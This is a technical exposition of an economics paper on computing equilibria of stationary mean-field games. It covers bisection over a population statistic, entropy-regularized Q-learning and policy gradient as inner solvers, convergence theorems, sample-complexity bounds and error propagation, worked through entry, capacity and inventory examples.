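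In a footnote to that version, Light suggested adding a little random noise to the learned Q-values so that no two are exactly equal. This removes a tie at any given m, but not the jump in F. If the noise adds 0.01 to the value of entering, players switch at 0.61 instead of 0.60, and F still drops from 1 to 0. Light also suggested in the footnote replacing the maximum with a smooth rule, and the September 2026 revision makes such a rule part of the model.

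### The entropy term

The revised version adds the entropy bonus to each period's payoff. Given the Q-values in some state, a player chooses action probabilities p(a) to maximise

Σ_a p(a) Q(a) − λ Σ_a p(a) log p(a).

The solution is the logit rule, and the highest attainable total is λ log Σ_a exp(Q(a)/λ). This expression replaces the maximum in the Bellman equation. The result is the soft Bellman equation,

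Q_λ(x,a,m) = π(x,a,m) + β Σ_y P(y|x,a,m) λ log Σ_ã exp(Q_λ(y,ã,m)/λ),

where ã runs over the actions available in the next state y. The policy is

σ_λ(a|x,m) = exp(Q_λ(x,a,m)/λ) / Σ_ã exp(Q_λ(x,ã,m)/λ),

with the sum now over the actions available in x.

The new expression is a smoothed maximum. For Q-values of 1 and 0.9 and λ = 0.1, it equals 1.031, and the player chooses the better action with probability 0.73. With λ = 0.0001, it is almost exactly 1, and the player almost never chooses the worse action. The smoothed maximum never changes by more than the largest change in the Q-values, so value iteration still shrinks errors by a factor of β.

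For any λ above zero, the logit policy is unique and varies continuously with the Q-values, which fixes the step that failed in the proof. Light's revised Theorem 1 therefore states that bisection converges to an equilibrium of the regularized game, without assuming that optimal actions are unique in the original game.

The logit rule also makes ergodicity easier to satisfy. In the unregularized entry game, players who always enter never return to state 0, so the chain is not ergodic. Under the logit rule, every available action has positive probability, so a player can get from one state to another whenever some sequence of actions allows it.

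The regularized equilibrium is only approximately an equilibrium of the original game, and Light bounds the error in three steps:

- A player in the regularized game could use the best deterministic policy of the original game, which has zero entropy. The regularized value V_λ(x,m) is therefore at least as high as the original value V(x,m).
- With at most A_max actions in any state, the entropy is at most log A_max. The bonuses therefore add no more than λ log(A_max)/(1 − β) to the discounted total.
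- Without the bonuses, the regularized policy consequently earns at least V(x,m) − λ log(A_max)/(1 − β).

The population distribution is exactly invariant under this policy, so the result is an ε-MFE with

ε = λ log(A_max)/(1 − β).

With two actions and β = 0.95, this bound is about 1.39 for λ = 0.1 and 0.0014 for λ = 0.0001. The true loss can be much smaller. In the entry game with the same β, players lose about 0.25 at λ = 0.1 and 0.0003 at λ = 0.0001. In Light's inventory game, where retailers choose among up to ten stock levels and he sets λ = 0.0001, the bound is 0.0046, which is small compared with the unit price of 30.

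Unlike repeated best response, bisection converges for every positive λ, so the analyst can choose λ for accuracy alone.

A very small λ requires more precise calculation. With λ = 0.0001, F is so steep in the entry game that an error of 0.001 in m makes almost everyone enter or almost everyone stay out. To get the share of entrants right to within 0.01, m must be correct to within about 0.000004, which takes 18 rounds of bisection instead of ten. Pieroni's notes allow the search to stop either when successive midpoints are close together or when f is close to zero, but when F is this steep, only a small f shows that the policy and the population are consistent.

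Value iteration needs similar care. In the inventory game, Light stops it once no value changes by more than 0.0001 in one pass. With β = 0.95, the remaining error could be as large as 0.0019, or 19 times λ. If an error of this size affected two nearly equal actions differently, the logit probabilities would be badly wrong. By then the errors are usually almost the same in every state, so they largely cancel when the player compares actions, but the stopping rule does not guarantee this. His calculations for the capacity game are much more accurate and satisfy the Bellman equation to about ten decimal places. Q-values learned by Q-learning have far larger errors than those computed from a known model, so a small λ becomes a more serious problem.

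The bound on ε also concerns payoffs only. It does not say how close m is to its value in an exact equilibrium. At λ = 0.1, the two are about 0.03 apart in the entry game. Light proves that if λ goes to zero and the regularized equilibria converge, their limit is an exact MFE. He uses this to show that exact equilibria exist even in some games with infinitely many states. In the entry game, the logit rule requires

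0.6 − m = λ log(m/(1 − m)),

so m approaches 0.6 as λ shrinks, and the probability of entering approaches 0.6 with it. The regularized game thus leads to the mixed policy that the unregularized search misses. At λ = 0.0001, a payoff advantage of just 0.00004 for entering is enough to make players enter with a probability of about 0.6.

### When no entropy term is needed

If actions are continuous, the best action can be unique for every m and still change with m. Light shows this happens in the capacity game when a firm can choose any investment a between a small positive minimum and 1.

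A successful investment leaves the firm one unit of capacity above where it would otherwise have been. If the firm does not lose a unit that period, success takes it from x to x + 1 instead of leaving it at x. If it does lose one, success keeps it at x instead of letting it fall to x − 1. With V as the value function and δ as the probability of losing a unit, success is therefore worth on average

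B = (1 − δ)[V(x+1,m) − V(x,m)] + δ[V(x,m) − V(x−1,m)].

Success has probability a/(1 + a), so the firm chooses a to maximise

βB · a/(1 + a) − c(a),

where c(a) is the cost of investment. More capacity is always worth more, so B is positive. The probability of success rises more and more slowly with a, while the cost rises at a constant or increasing rate. The objective is thus strictly concave: its graph bends downward everywhere and has a single highest point. As m changes, B changes continuously, and the best investment moves with it.

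In his simulations, Light uses c(a) = 150a³ and β = 0.98. As long as the best investment lies strictly between the two limits, it solves

450 a²(1 + a)² = 0.98 B.

The firm invests 0.50 if success is worth 258 and 0.53 if it is worth 300. No value of B makes two investments tie.

For the exact version of this game, f is continuous without any entropy term, and its roots are exact equilibria. For computation, however, Light restricts investment to 20 levels, from 0.05 to 1 in steps of 0.05. A firm then switches from 0.50 to 0.55 at some value of B where the two tie, so he uses λ = 0.0001 here too. With 20 actions and β = 0.98, the error bound is 0.015, which is tiny compared with the cost of 150 for the highest investment.

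### Earlier searches over one number

Economists searched over a single price or quantity to find an equilibrium long before the literature on learning in mean-field games. A well-known example is *Uninsured Idiosyncratic Risk and Aggregate Saving* (Aiyagari, 1993), which models many households that save as a precaution because their earnings fluctuate and they cannot insure them. The paper estimates that this motive raises the aggregate saving rate by less than three percentage points for plausible parameter values.

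Households in the model affect one another only through prices, which depend on aggregate capital. QuantEcon's *The Aiyagari Model* sets out the equilibrium calculation. It starts with a proposed value K for aggregate capital, finds the implied interest rate and wage, solves for the households' best savings policy, and computes average capital in the resulting long-run distribution. If this average equals K, the economy is in a stationary equilibrium. With K in place of m, this is the condition F(m) = m. The lecture notes *Notes on Aiyagari (1994)* explain that the problem is manageable, even though the distribution of households is infinite-dimensional, because the interest rate stays fixed in a stationary equilibrium.

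Weintraub, Benkard and Van Roy (2007), in *Computational Methods for Oblivious Equilibrium*, also use bisection in industry models, to find the rate at which new firms enter. They start with an interval from zero to a rate so high that entry could not be profitable. At each midpoint they compute what a new firm can expect to earn. If this exceeds the cost of entering, they raise the lower end of the interval to the midpoint. Otherwise they reduce the upper end to the midpoint.

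A firm's profit depends on how many firms there are at each quality level, which depends on rivals' investment and exit decisions as well as on the entry rate. For each entry rate, Weintraub and colleagues therefore have to find a strategy that is a best response to itself. They do this by repeated best response with shrinking steps, a kind of loop that can fail to converge. In their experiments the whole procedure always finished in less than 30 seconds, but they write that whether it must finish at all "remains an open issue".

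Light's method avoids this inner loop because m is all a player needs to know about the others. He applies the method to a related model of quality competition with no entry or exit. In a large market, the operating profit of a firm with quality x is proportional to (x + 1)^θ/m, where θ measures how much consumers value quality and m is the population average of (x + 1)^θ. Once m is fixed, the firm faces an ordinary decision problem, regardless of how its rivals' qualities are distributed.

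He presents his algorithms as the first with global convergence guarantees for stationary mean-field games with this kind of interaction. "Global" means the search can start far from an equilibrium. Whether they are the first depends on how one defines the class of games, since Adlakha and Johari had already proved convergence from the lowest and highest starting points for games with complementarities. The search itself is not new either. In a savings model where the best policy is unique and continuous, the same short argument about a change of sign would have been enough.

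Light adds a theorem that covers all these applications, including games in which the population affects transitions as well as payoffs. Its conditions are easier to check than a contraction. An economist has to verify that payoffs and transitions vary continuously with m and that each value of m leads to a single long-run distribution, while the entropy term handles ties. Each round requires solving only an ordinary decision problem, so the analyst can replace value iteration with Q-learning when the payoffs and transition probabilities are unknown.

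## Learning the best response and the population from samples

At every midpoint, bisection requires a best response to m and the invariant distribution that results when everyone uses that response. An analyst who does not know the payoffs or transition probabilities cannot compute either exactly, but can estimate both with a simulator. Light's Algorithm 2 keeps the bisection but estimates the best response with Q-learning instead of value iteration, and the invariant distribution with a long simulation instead of a system of linear equations.

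### Algorithm 2

The analyst chooses a number of learning updates H, a number of simulated transitions K and a tolerance δ, and starts with the interval [a,b]. Each round has five steps:

1. Set m to the midpoint of the interval and hold it there for the rest of the round.
2. Run H Q-learning updates in the simulator. This gives a table Q̂ with one number for each state and feasible action.
3. Form the logit policy σ̂, in which the probability of action a in state x is proportional to exp(Q̂(x,a)/λ).
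4. Simulate one player who follows σ̂ for K transitions. The share of periods that the player spends in each state is the estimated population distribution ŝ.
5. Compute f̂(m) = m − M(ŝ). If it is above δ, m becomes the new b. If it is below −δ, m becomes the new a. Otherwise stop.

Step 4 follows one player over many periods instead of many players in one period. In an ergodic Markov chain, both methods give the same share for each state in the long run. For example, if players in the entry game enter with probability 0.73, one player is in the market in about 73 per cent of periods, and about 73 per cent of a large population is in the market in any period. In the inventory game, where M also depends on actions, the analyst multiplies ŝ(x) by σ̂(a|x) to estimate the joint distribution of states and actions.

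A separate simulation is needed even though Q-learning has already produced a long record of visited states. A learner has to try actions that look bad, so those states reflect its exploration rather than its best response. If the learner in the entry game tries both actions equally often, it spends about half its time in the market at every value of m. An analyst who used that record would get f̂(m) ≈ m − 0.5 and report an equilibrium of 0.5 regardless of the payoffs.

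### The regularized Q-learning update

Suppose that in update h the simulated player is in state x_h, takes action a_h, receives the payoff π_h and moves to state x_{h+1}. The learner then changes one entry of the table:

Q_{h+1}(x_h,a_h) = (1 − γ_h) Q_h(x_h,a_h) + γ_h [ π_h + βλ log Σ_ã exp(Q_h(x_{h+1},ã)/λ) ],

where ã runs over the actions available in x_{h+1}.

The expression in square brackets is a new estimate of the value of a_h in x_h. Its first part is the payoff the player just received, which may be noisy. Its second part is the discounted value of the next state, which the learner computes from its current table using the smoothed maximum from the soft Bellman equation. The step size γ_h, between 0 and 1, determines how far the entry moves from its old value towards the new estimate.

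The payoff π_h has no entropy bonus because the Q-function measures value after the player has picked an action. The smoothed maximum includes the bonuses for randomizing in later periods. The transition probabilities do not appear, but the simulator draws x_{h+1} from them, so on average the bracket equals the right-hand side of the soft Bellman equation.

For example, take the entry game with m = 0.5, λ = 0.1 and β = 0.9, and start with a table of zeros. A player in state 0 enters, receives 0.1 and moves to state 1. The smoothed maximum of two zeros is 0.1 × log 2 = 0.069, so the new estimate is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.069 = 0.162. With a step size of 0.5, the table's value for entering from state 0 rises to 0.081. The logit rule now makes the player enter from state 0 with probability 0.69, while the correct probability is 0.73. In state 1 the player still chooses each action with probability 0.5,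 because the learner has not updated the values for that state.

Light proves that the table converges with probability one to the regularized Q-function Q_λ if three conditions hold:

- The learner updates every feasible pair of state and action infinitely often.
- The sampled payoffs and next states follow the model's distribution at the current m, and the payoffs have bounded second moments.
- For each pair, the step sizes add up to infinity, while their squares have a finite sum.

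Steps of 1/n for the n-th update of a pair satisfy the third condition. Their sum is infinite, so the table can move any distance from its starting values, and the sum of their squares is finite, so the accumulated noise settles. A constant step, such as the 0.003 that Light uses in his inventory experiment, violates the condition, so the table keeps fluctuating.

The proof uses the contraction in a single player's problem. On average, each update moves the table towards the result of one pass of value iteration, which is closer to Q_λ by a factor of β. Standard theory for asynchronous updates, which change one entry at a time, then implies that the table converges to Q_λ.

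While learning, the player can use a separate exploration rule instead of the logit policy. With λ = 0.0001, the logit policy would choose an action whose Q-value is 0.01 below the best with probability about e^(−100), so the learner would in practice never try that action again. If the simulator accepts any state and action, an analyst can also go through all state-action pairs in turn.

### Theorem 2 and its order of limits

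Theorem 2 of the revised paper assumes the three conditions above and that the Markov chain under the logit policy is ergodic at every m. It also assumes that the tolerance δ is zero and that H and K go to infinity at every midpoint. Then, with probability one, the midpoints converge to a number m* with F(m*) = m*. The policy and population distribution at m* form an equilibrium of the regularized game, so they are also an ε-MFE of the original game, with the same ε as for Algorithm 1.

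The proof considers one round at a time. Each midpoint m_t depends on the noise in earlier rounds, so Light conditions on everything observed before round t. This fixes m_t, and the learner draws new samples at that value. Q-learning then converges to the correct Q-function, and the logit policy converges with it because it is continuous in the Q-values. By the ergodic theorem, the simulated shares converge to the invariant distribution of this policy. Because M is also continuous, the measured residual f̂(m_t) equals the true residual f(m_t) with probability one. Since there are countably many rounds, this holds in all of them with probability one. Algorithm 2 therefore keeps the same half of the interval as Algorithm 1 in every round, and it converges because Algorithm 1 does.

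Q-learning converges from any starting values, so the analyst can begin each round with the table from the previous midpoint instead of a fresh one. As the interval shrinks, successive midpoints get closer together, so the old table becomes a better starting point.

However, the proof assumes that learning completes an infinite run at each midpoint before the search moves to the next, which no actual computation can do. In a finite run, the measured residual can have the wrong sign, so bisection can discard the wrong half and never return to it.

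Suppose Q-learning stops too early at m = 0.5 in the entry game and estimates the advantage of entering as −0.1 instead of 0.1. Players then appear to enter with probability 0.27, and f̂ is 0.23 instead of −0.23. The search keeps the interval from 0 to 0.5, although the equilibrium is at 0.571. Even if all later rounds are exact, their residuals are all negative and the midpoints converge to 0.5. The analyst can at least notice the mistake, because the residual stays near −0.23 instead of approaching zero. Increasing H and K each round does not rule out this failure, since the early rounds are still finite.

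The search is much more likely to get the sign of the residual wrong near the equilibrium, but the resulting error is smaller. In the seventh round of the example from the previous section, m is 0.570 and the true residual is −0.003. With a perfectly learned policy and K = 1,000, the simulated share of entrants has a standard deviation of 0.016, so the sign is wrong about 41 per cent of the time. When it is wrong, the interval the search keeps misses the root by only 0.001. The tolerance δ lets the search stop instead of acting on such a small residual.

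If H is finite and only K goes to infinity, the simulation measures the population's response to an imperfect policy. This response approaches F(m) only as H grows too. But within a round, the simulation can start before the policy is final. In a lemma for his method with several interaction variables, Light shows that one trajectory can continue while the policy improves. If the transition probabilities converge and their limit has a unique invariant distribution, the share of time the trajectory spends in each state converges to that distribution.

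### Replacing Q-learning

Theorem 2 relies on only one property of Q-learning, that the learned policy converges to the regularized best response at any fixed m. Any other method with this property can replace Q-learning without changing the rest of the proof. Since the player faces an ordinary decision problem while m is fixed, the analyst can draw on the literature on single-agent reinforcement learning.

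The February 2025 version instead required convergence to the optimal policy of the original game, and named double Q-learning and policy gradient methods as alternatives. Under the revised theorem, a method that finds an optimal policy of the original game is not enough. For example, at m = 0.599 in the entry game, such a method correctly makes everyone enter, while the regularized best response at λ = 0.1 makes 50 per cent enter.

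| Inner method | What it converges to | Meets the 2026 condition |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning with the smoothed maximum | Regularized Q-function | Yes |
| Estimated model, solved with the soft Bellman equation | Regularized Q-function | Yes |
| Ordinary or double Q-learning | Q-function of the original game | No |
| Policy gradient without an entropy term | Optimal value in the original game | No |
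| Natural policy gradient with an entropy term | Regularized best response | Yes, given exact gradients |

Methods that meet the condition can still differ enormously in speed.

### How fast Q-learning converges

Step sizes that meet the conditions for convergence can still make learning very slow. If there is no sampling noise, and the learner updates all entries together, starting with each too low by the same amount, then a step of size γ multiplies the error by 1 − γ(1 − β). If the nth step has size 1/n, the error after n updates is roughly n^(−(1−β)) times its initial size. With β = 0.95, it takes about 5 × 10^19 updates to shrink the error tenfold.

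Steps of 1/(1 + (1 − β)n) satisfy the same two conditions on their sums, but they divide the initial error by exactly 1 + (1 − β)n after n updates, so a tenfold reduction takes 180 updates. The logit policy depends only on differences between Q-values, so an error common to all entries would not change it. Errors that vary across states do change it, and they can fade almost as slowly as a common error when players' states change slowly, as firms' capacities do.

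This calculation explains a comparison in Li, Cai and colleagues (2021), in *Is Q-Learning Minimax Optimal?*, who collect bounds on the number of samples that ordinary Q-learning needs. The bound for steps of 1/n, from a 2003 paper by Even-Dar and Mansour, contains the factor 2^(1/(1−β)), which is about a million for β = 0.95 and 10^15 for β = 0.98. With the rescaled steps, or with a suitably small constant step, Li, Cai and colleagues prove that a total of about

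N / ((1 − β)^4 ε²)

samples is enough to bring all Q-values within ε of the truth with high probability. N is the number of state-action pairs, payoffs lie between 0 and 1, and the formula leaves out constants and logarithms. With β = 0.95 and ε = 0.1, this is on the order of 16 million samples per pair.

The bound applies when the simulator returns a sample for every pair in each round. If the learner instead follows a single simulated player, the number of updates is on the order of

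1/(μ_min (1 − β)^4 ε²) + t_mix/(μ_min (1 − β)).

Here μ_min is the share of periods in which the rarest state-action pair occurs, and t_mix is the number of periods until the chain's distribution barely depends on where it started.

In the capacity game, μ_min can be tiny. If a firm explores by choosing among its 20 investment levels at random, its capacity rises with probability 0.156 and falls with probability 0.347, so each capacity level is less than half as common as the one below it. The firm spends about one period in 60 trillion at the highest of the 40 capacity levels. It would still visit every pair infinitely often, as Theorem 2 requires, but some pairs too rarely for any practical simulation. Restarting the simulated player in random states solves the problem, and Light does this after every 100 transitions in his inventory experiment.

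Light cites these bounds in his error analysis, but Li, Cai and colleagues prove them only for the ordinary maximum. Part of their argument should carry over, because it uses inequalities that also hold for the smoothed maximum, which is a convex function of the Q-values. An older bound by Qu and Wierman is looser, but it covers contractions in general, including the regularized update.

More recently, Jeong and Lee (2024), in *Finite-Time Error Analysis of Soft Q-Learning*, studied the regularized update itself with a constant step size γ and independently drawn state-action pairs. In their analysis, each update multiplies the effect of the starting values by 1 − γ d_min (1 − β), where d_min is the probability of drawing the rarest pair. For 800 equally likely pairs, β = 0.98 and γ = 0.1, this effect takes about 920,000 updates to shrink tenfold. A noise term proportional to γ remains however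 long the learner runs.

Jeong and Lee also measure the error against the Q-function of the original game rather than Q_λ. That error cannot go to zero for a fixed λ, because the regularized Q-function includes the entropy bonuses. Algorithm 2 needs a bound on the distance between the table and Q_λ, which their result does not provide.

They also analyse a version of the update that replaces the smoothed maximum with the average Q-value under the logit policy. The two differ only by the entropy bonus. For Q-values of 1 and 0.9 and λ = 0.1, the smoothed maximum is 1.031 and the average is 0.973. But the average can produce several fixed points, so an analyst who used it could get different policies at the same m, and F(m) would no longer be well defined.

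Two other papers study regularized learning under conditions closer to a practical simulation. *A Two-Timescale Primal-Dual Framework for Reinforcement Learning via Online Dual Variable Guidance* (2025) treats the regularized decision problem as constrained optimisation over Q-functions. It proves convergence with probability one, and a convergence rate, for learning from a single trajectory along which the player's policy may change. *Entropy-Regularized Mean-Field Games with Average-Reward Criterion* uses Q-learning at a fixed population. Because its players do not discount future rewards, the algorithm subtracts a common offset from all Q-values in each round to stop them drifting up or down together, which does not affect the logit policy.

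Two other recent papers study learners that store a parametric function instead of a table. *On the Convergence of Semi-Gradient TD* (2026) proves exponential convergence for one form of regularized Q-learning. Its "mean field" is a distribution over the parameters of the learned function, not a population of players. *On Gaussian approximation for entropy-regularized Q-learning with function approximation* (2026) derives a central limit theorem for the learned parameters after finitely many updates, which could support confidence intervals for Q-values.

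### Estimating the model first

The analyst can also use the simulator to estimate the unknown payoffs and transition probabilities, and then solve the estimated model by value iteration. For each state and action, the estimates are the average payoff and the share of samples that led to each next state. Let T be one pass of value iteration in the true model and T̂ one pass in the estimated model. The contraction property gives

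‖Q̂ − Q_λ‖ ≤ ‖T̂Q_λ − TQ_λ‖ / (1 − β).

As the number of samples for each pair grows, the estimates converge to the true values and the right-hand side goes to zero. The method therefore meets the condition of Theorem 2, and it has no step sizes to choose.

Estimating a model can also take fewer samples. For the ordinary decision problem, Li, Cai and colleagues report that it takes on the order of N/((1 − β)³ε²) samples, and that no method can do better in the worst case. Ordinary Q-learning needs more by a factor of 1/(1 − β), which is 20 for β = 0.95 and 50 for β = 0.98. They construct a problem with four states and two actions in which Q-learning is that slow, so the gap is not due to a weakness in their proof.

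An estimated model also lets the analyst reuse data between rounds. In the capacity game, m affects payoffs but not transitions. An analyst who knows this can pool the transition samples from all midpoints, so after 15 rounds the transition estimates use 15 times as many samples as after the first. The analyst can then calculate the invariant distribution from the estimated transition probabilities instead of running the simulation in step 4.

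The main disadvantage of estimating the model is the memory it requires. A general model with 40 states and 20 actions has 32,000 transition probabilities, compared with 800 Q-values. Memory is not a problem in this game, where each action leads to at most three states, but in general the number of probabilities grows with the square of the number of states. For games as small as Light's examples, estimating the model seems the better choice.

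### Overestimation and double Q-learning

The slow four-state problem relies on a well-known bias. When two actions are equally good and their estimated values contain independent errors, the larger estimate is too high on average. Ordinary Q-learning uses this larger estimate as the value of the state and passes the bias on to the states that lead to it. If the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.01, the bias is 0.0056.

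The smoothed maximum reduces the bias if λ is large compared with the errors. For the same two actions, the bias is approximately the variance of the errors divided by 4λ, or 0.00025 with λ = 0.1. With λ = 0.0001, the smoothed maximum is almost the same as the ordinary one, so the approximation no longer applies and the bias is again about 0.0056.

Double Q-learning, which Hado van Hasselt introduced in 2010, keeps two tables of value estimates with separate errors. The learner picks the best action according to one table and takes that action's value from the other, so an overestimate in the first does not inflate the result. Li, Cai and colleagues mention a proof by Xiong and colleagues that double Q-learning converges in finite time, but consider it unclear whether the method needs fewer samples than ordinary Q-learning.

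Both methods converge to the Q-function of the original game, so they fail the condition of the revised theorem. A simple way to use them anyway is to learn the ordinary Q-function at m and apply the logit rule to it once at the end.

The resulting policy differs from the regularized best response because the Q-values contain no future entropy bonuses. But it varies continuously with m and gives every action a positive probability, so bisection converges for the same reasons as before. In each period the player loses at most λ log A_max in Q-value compared with the best action, so the total discounted loss is at most λ log(A_max)/(1 − β). The resulting ε-MFE therefore has the same error bound as in the regularized game, and the sample bounds for ordinary Q-learning apply to it directly. In the entry game the two policies are identical, because entering and staying out have the same future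 value.

### Policy gradient

A policy gradient method changes the action probabilities directly, in the direction that most increases the player's expected payoff. In an appendix to the February 2025 version, Light proposed a variant of Algorithm 2 that uses policy gradient instead of Q-learning.

The learner can represent the policy in two ways. With direct parameterization, the parameters are the action probabilities themselves, and the learner corrects them after each step to keep them non-negative and summing to one. With softmax parameterization, each state-action pair has a number θ(x,a), and the probability of an action is proportional to exp(θ(x,a)). Light cites Agarwal and colleagues (2021) and Bhandari and Russo (2024) for proofs that such methods converge to the optimal value. The softmax formula resembles the logit rule but uses free parameters instead of Q-values. Without an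 entropy term, the differences between the θ's grow without limit, and the policy becomes nearly deterministic.

The guarantee for softmax parameterization can be of little practical use. Li, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge*, construct decision problems with at most three actions per state in which the method needs at least

(c₁/η) |S|^(2^(c₂/(1−β)))

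updates to bring the average loss down to 0.07. Here |S| is the number of states, η is the step size, and c₁ and c₂ are positive constants. The method starts from uniform randomization and knows every gradient exactly, so more samples would not help.

The gradient for an action is proportional to the probability of choosing it. If a good action looks bad at first, its probability falls, and the gradient is then too small to raise it again quickly. In the constructed problems, the states form a chain in which learning at one state depends on progress already made at others. If the state two places earlier takes T updates to learn, a state takes at least on the order of T^1.5. For example, if one state takes 1,000 updates and constants are ignored, the states two, four and six places later take at least about 30,000, 6 million and 13 billion.

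The theorem implies that a proof of eventual convergence gives very little information about running time. It does not prove that policy gradient would fail in Light's applications, because it requires a number of states of order (1 − β)^(−6), which is about 1.6 × 10^10 for β = 0.98, while the capacity game has 40 states.

Bisection also slows learning for the method without entropy, because it moves m towards values at which actions are nearly tied. In the entry game, let Δ = 0.6 − m be the advantage of entering, and suppose the learner follows the gradient of the current payoff in very small steps. After steps with a total size of t, the probability of the worse action is about 1/(2Δt). Reducing this probability to 0.005 takes t = 1,000 when Δ = 0.1, but t = 100,000 when Δ = 0.001.

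An entropy term gives the learner a definite target. Write p for the probability of entering and z for the difference between the two θ's. The gradient now changes z at the rate

2p(1 − p)(Δ − λz),

so z settles at Δ/λ, which is exactly the logit rule. Near the equilibrium, the remaining error shrinks by a factor of e each time t increases by about 1/(2λp(1 − p)). That is about 20 for λ = 0.1, but about 21,000 for λ = 0.0001. A small λ therefore makes this method slow.

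Natural policy gradient rescales the gradient so that an action's current probability no longer slows its own correction. Li, Wei and colleagues report a bound by Agarwal and colleagues of order 1/((1 − β)²ε) updates for the problem without entropy, regardless of the number of states. They also cite work by Cen and colleagues on regularized problems. With an entropy term, the update in the entry game is

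z ← (1 − ηλ)z + ηΔ.

If the learner knows Δ, a step size of η = 1/λ reaches the logit rule in a single update, however small λ is. When payoffs are unknown, the learner has to estimate the values of both actions from samples, and an error of e in Δ changes z by e/λ.

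## How errors from finite data carry through

Theorem 2 assumes that Q-learning and the population simulation run forever at every midpoint. When H and K are finite, the learned Q-table, the simulated population and the measured residual f̂(m) that guides the search all contain errors. Light bounds the effect of these errors on the final answer in an appendix to the September 2026 revision.

The largest error in the table after H updates is η_H, so |Q̂(x,a) − Q_λ(x,a,m)| ≤ η_H for every state and action. The sampling error after K simulated transitions, η_K, is the distance between the simulated shares ŝ and the invariant distribution of the learned policy σ̂. Because the comparison is with the learned policy, η_K includes only the randomness of the simulation, not mistakes in the policy. The distance between two distributions is again the sum of the absolute differences in their probabilities.

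Anahtarci and colleagues split their algorithm's error in a similar way, but they rely on a contraction to stop errors from building up between rounds. Light needs a different argument for the last step, which goes from the residual to the equilibrium.

### From the Q-table to the residual

The learner turns Q-values into action probabilities with the logit rule. In every state, the resulting policy error satisfies

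Σ_a |σ̂(a|x) − σ_λ(a|x,m)| ≤ η_H/λ.

To prove this, Light moves the Q-values of one state in a straight line from the correct ones to the learned ones. Let v(a) be the total change for action a. When the current action probabilities are p(a), they change at a combined rate of

(1/λ) Σ_a p(a) |v(a) − v̄|, with v̄ = Σ_a p(a) v(a).

The sum is the average distance of v from its mean, which is at most the standard deviation of v. The standard deviation is at most the largest |v(a)|, which is at most η_H.

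The bound is almost exact when two actions are equally good. If λ = 0.1 and the table is 0.001 too high for one action and 0.001 too low for the other, the player chooses the first with probability 0.505 instead of 0.5, which is a policy error of 0.01.

*Entropy-Regularized Mean-Field Games with Average-Reward Criterion* proves the same bound, and a sharper one that ignores any error common to all actions. For its version of Q-learning, it also shows that the mean-square error of the Q-table after n updates falls in proportion to 1/n, with constants that do not depend on λ. In that setting, a small λ worsens the error bound only at the step where the learner converts Q-values into probabilities.

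A policy error also changes the long-run population. Let ω_I(r) be the largest change in the invariant distribution that a policy error of size r can cause at any m. Light assumes that ω_I(r) goes to zero with r. With finitely many states, this holds if transition probabilities are continuous and players who use the exact regularized response can reach any state from any other.

The size of ω_I(r) depends on how fast players' states change. Suppose there are two states, and players leave each of them with probability 0.01 per period, so that half the population is in each. If an error raises one of these probabilities to 0.011, the long-run share in the other state rises from 0.5 to 0.524. If players instead left each state with probability 0.5, the same error of 0.001 would raise the share by only 0.0005.

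More generally, suppose that one period under the correct transition matrix L shrinks the distance between any two population distributions by a factor of at most 1 − c. Let s be the invariant distribution of L, and s′ that of a slightly wrong matrix L′. Then s′ − s = s′(L′ − L) + (s′ − s)L, so

‖s′ − s‖ ≤ ‖L′ − L‖/c,

where ‖L′ − L‖ is the largest error in any row. The slow example has c = 0.02, so errors can grow by a factor of up to 50. A two-state routing game in *Entropy-Regularized Mean-Field Games with Average-Reward Criterion* has c of at least 0.68. In the capacity game c is zero, because capacity moves by at most one level per period, so an analyst would have to apply the argument to many periods at once.

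Slow movement also increases the sampling error, because successive states of the simulated player are very similar. In the slow example, 200,000 transitions provide only about as much information as 2,000 independent draws.

The last link is the function M. Let ω_M(r) be the largest change in M that an error of r in the joint distribution of states and actions can cause. Adding up the errors gives

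|f̂(m) − f(m)| ≤ e, where e = ω_M(η_H/λ + η_K + ω_I(η_H/λ)).

The policy error η_H/λ appears once on its own because M may depend on actions as well as states.

Tracking the whole distribution can make this bound loose. In the capacity game, where capacity ranges from 0 to 39, a distribution error of r can change average capacity by up to 19.5r. With 200,000 independent draws over 40 states, the expected distribution error is at most 0.014 by a standard bound, which would allow an error of 0.28 in average capacity. But the standard deviation of the simulated average is at most 0.044, because a distribution on this range has a standard deviation of at most 19.5.

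In the entry game, we can calculate the error directly. With λ = 0.1, η_H = 0.001 and K = 10,000, the probability of entering is off by at most 0.005 in each state, and so is the long-run share of entrants. The simulated share has a standard deviation of about 0.005, so it is within 0.0165 of the long-run share with probability 99.9 per cent. Adding 0.005 and 0.0165 gives a total error e of 0.0215.

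### From the residual to an equilibrium

If f is nearly flat, m can have a small residual and still be far from every equilibrium. Light therefore defines b(r) as the largest distance from any m with |f(m)| ≤ r to its nearest equilibrium.

His Proposition 4 applies to any search that ends at a point m with |f̂(m)| ≤ δ. The true residual is then at most δ + e, so the regularized game has an equilibrium m* with

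|m − m*| ≤ d, where d = b(δ + e).

The errors in the learned policy and the simulated population, compared with those at m*, add up to at most

η_H/λ + η_K + ω_I(η_H/λ) + ω_λ(d).

The last term is the largest change in the exact regularized response and its invariant distribution when m moves by d.

Continuity is enough to make b(r) go to zero with r. Suppose points with residuals shrinking to zero all stayed at least some fixed distance from every equilibrium. A subsequence would then converge to a point with zero residual, which is an equilibrium, and this contradicts the assumption.

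How fast b(r) shrinks depends on F. If F is decreasing, −F(m) rises with m, so f rises at least as fast as m and b(r) ≤ r. This case covers the entry and capacity games. If F is a contraction with factor κ, then b(r) ≤ r/(1 − κ). Errors in repeated best response can accumulate by the same factor, 1/(1 − κ).

The difficult case is an increasing F with a slope close to 1. For example, if F(m) = m − (m − 0.5)³, the residual is (m − 0.5)³ and b(r) is the cube root of r. With a residual of 0.001, m can then be 0.1 away from the equilibrium. Getting ten times closer requires a residual a thousand times smaller, and about a million times as much data if errors fall with the square root of the sample size. The function f can also come close to zero without reaching it, far from any equilibrium, and a search that stops there returns a false equilibrium.

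Bisection gives an additional guarantee, which Light states as Proposition 6. Suppose the tolerance δ is at least e, and the search moves an end of the interval only when |f̂(m)| > δ. Then f̂ has the same sign as f at every move, and the interval always contains an equilibrium. If the search stops at a midpoint, its distance from the nearest equilibrium is at most

min{b(δ + e), half the length of the current interval}.

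If it makes T moves without stopping, the next midpoint is within 1/2^(T+1) of the original interval's length from an equilibrium.

In the entry game with the numbers above, setting δ = e = 0.0215 limits the true residual at the stopping point to 0.043. Since f has a slope of about 3.4 there, m is within about 0.012 of the regularized equilibrium. Regularization moves the equilibrium by more than twice that distance.

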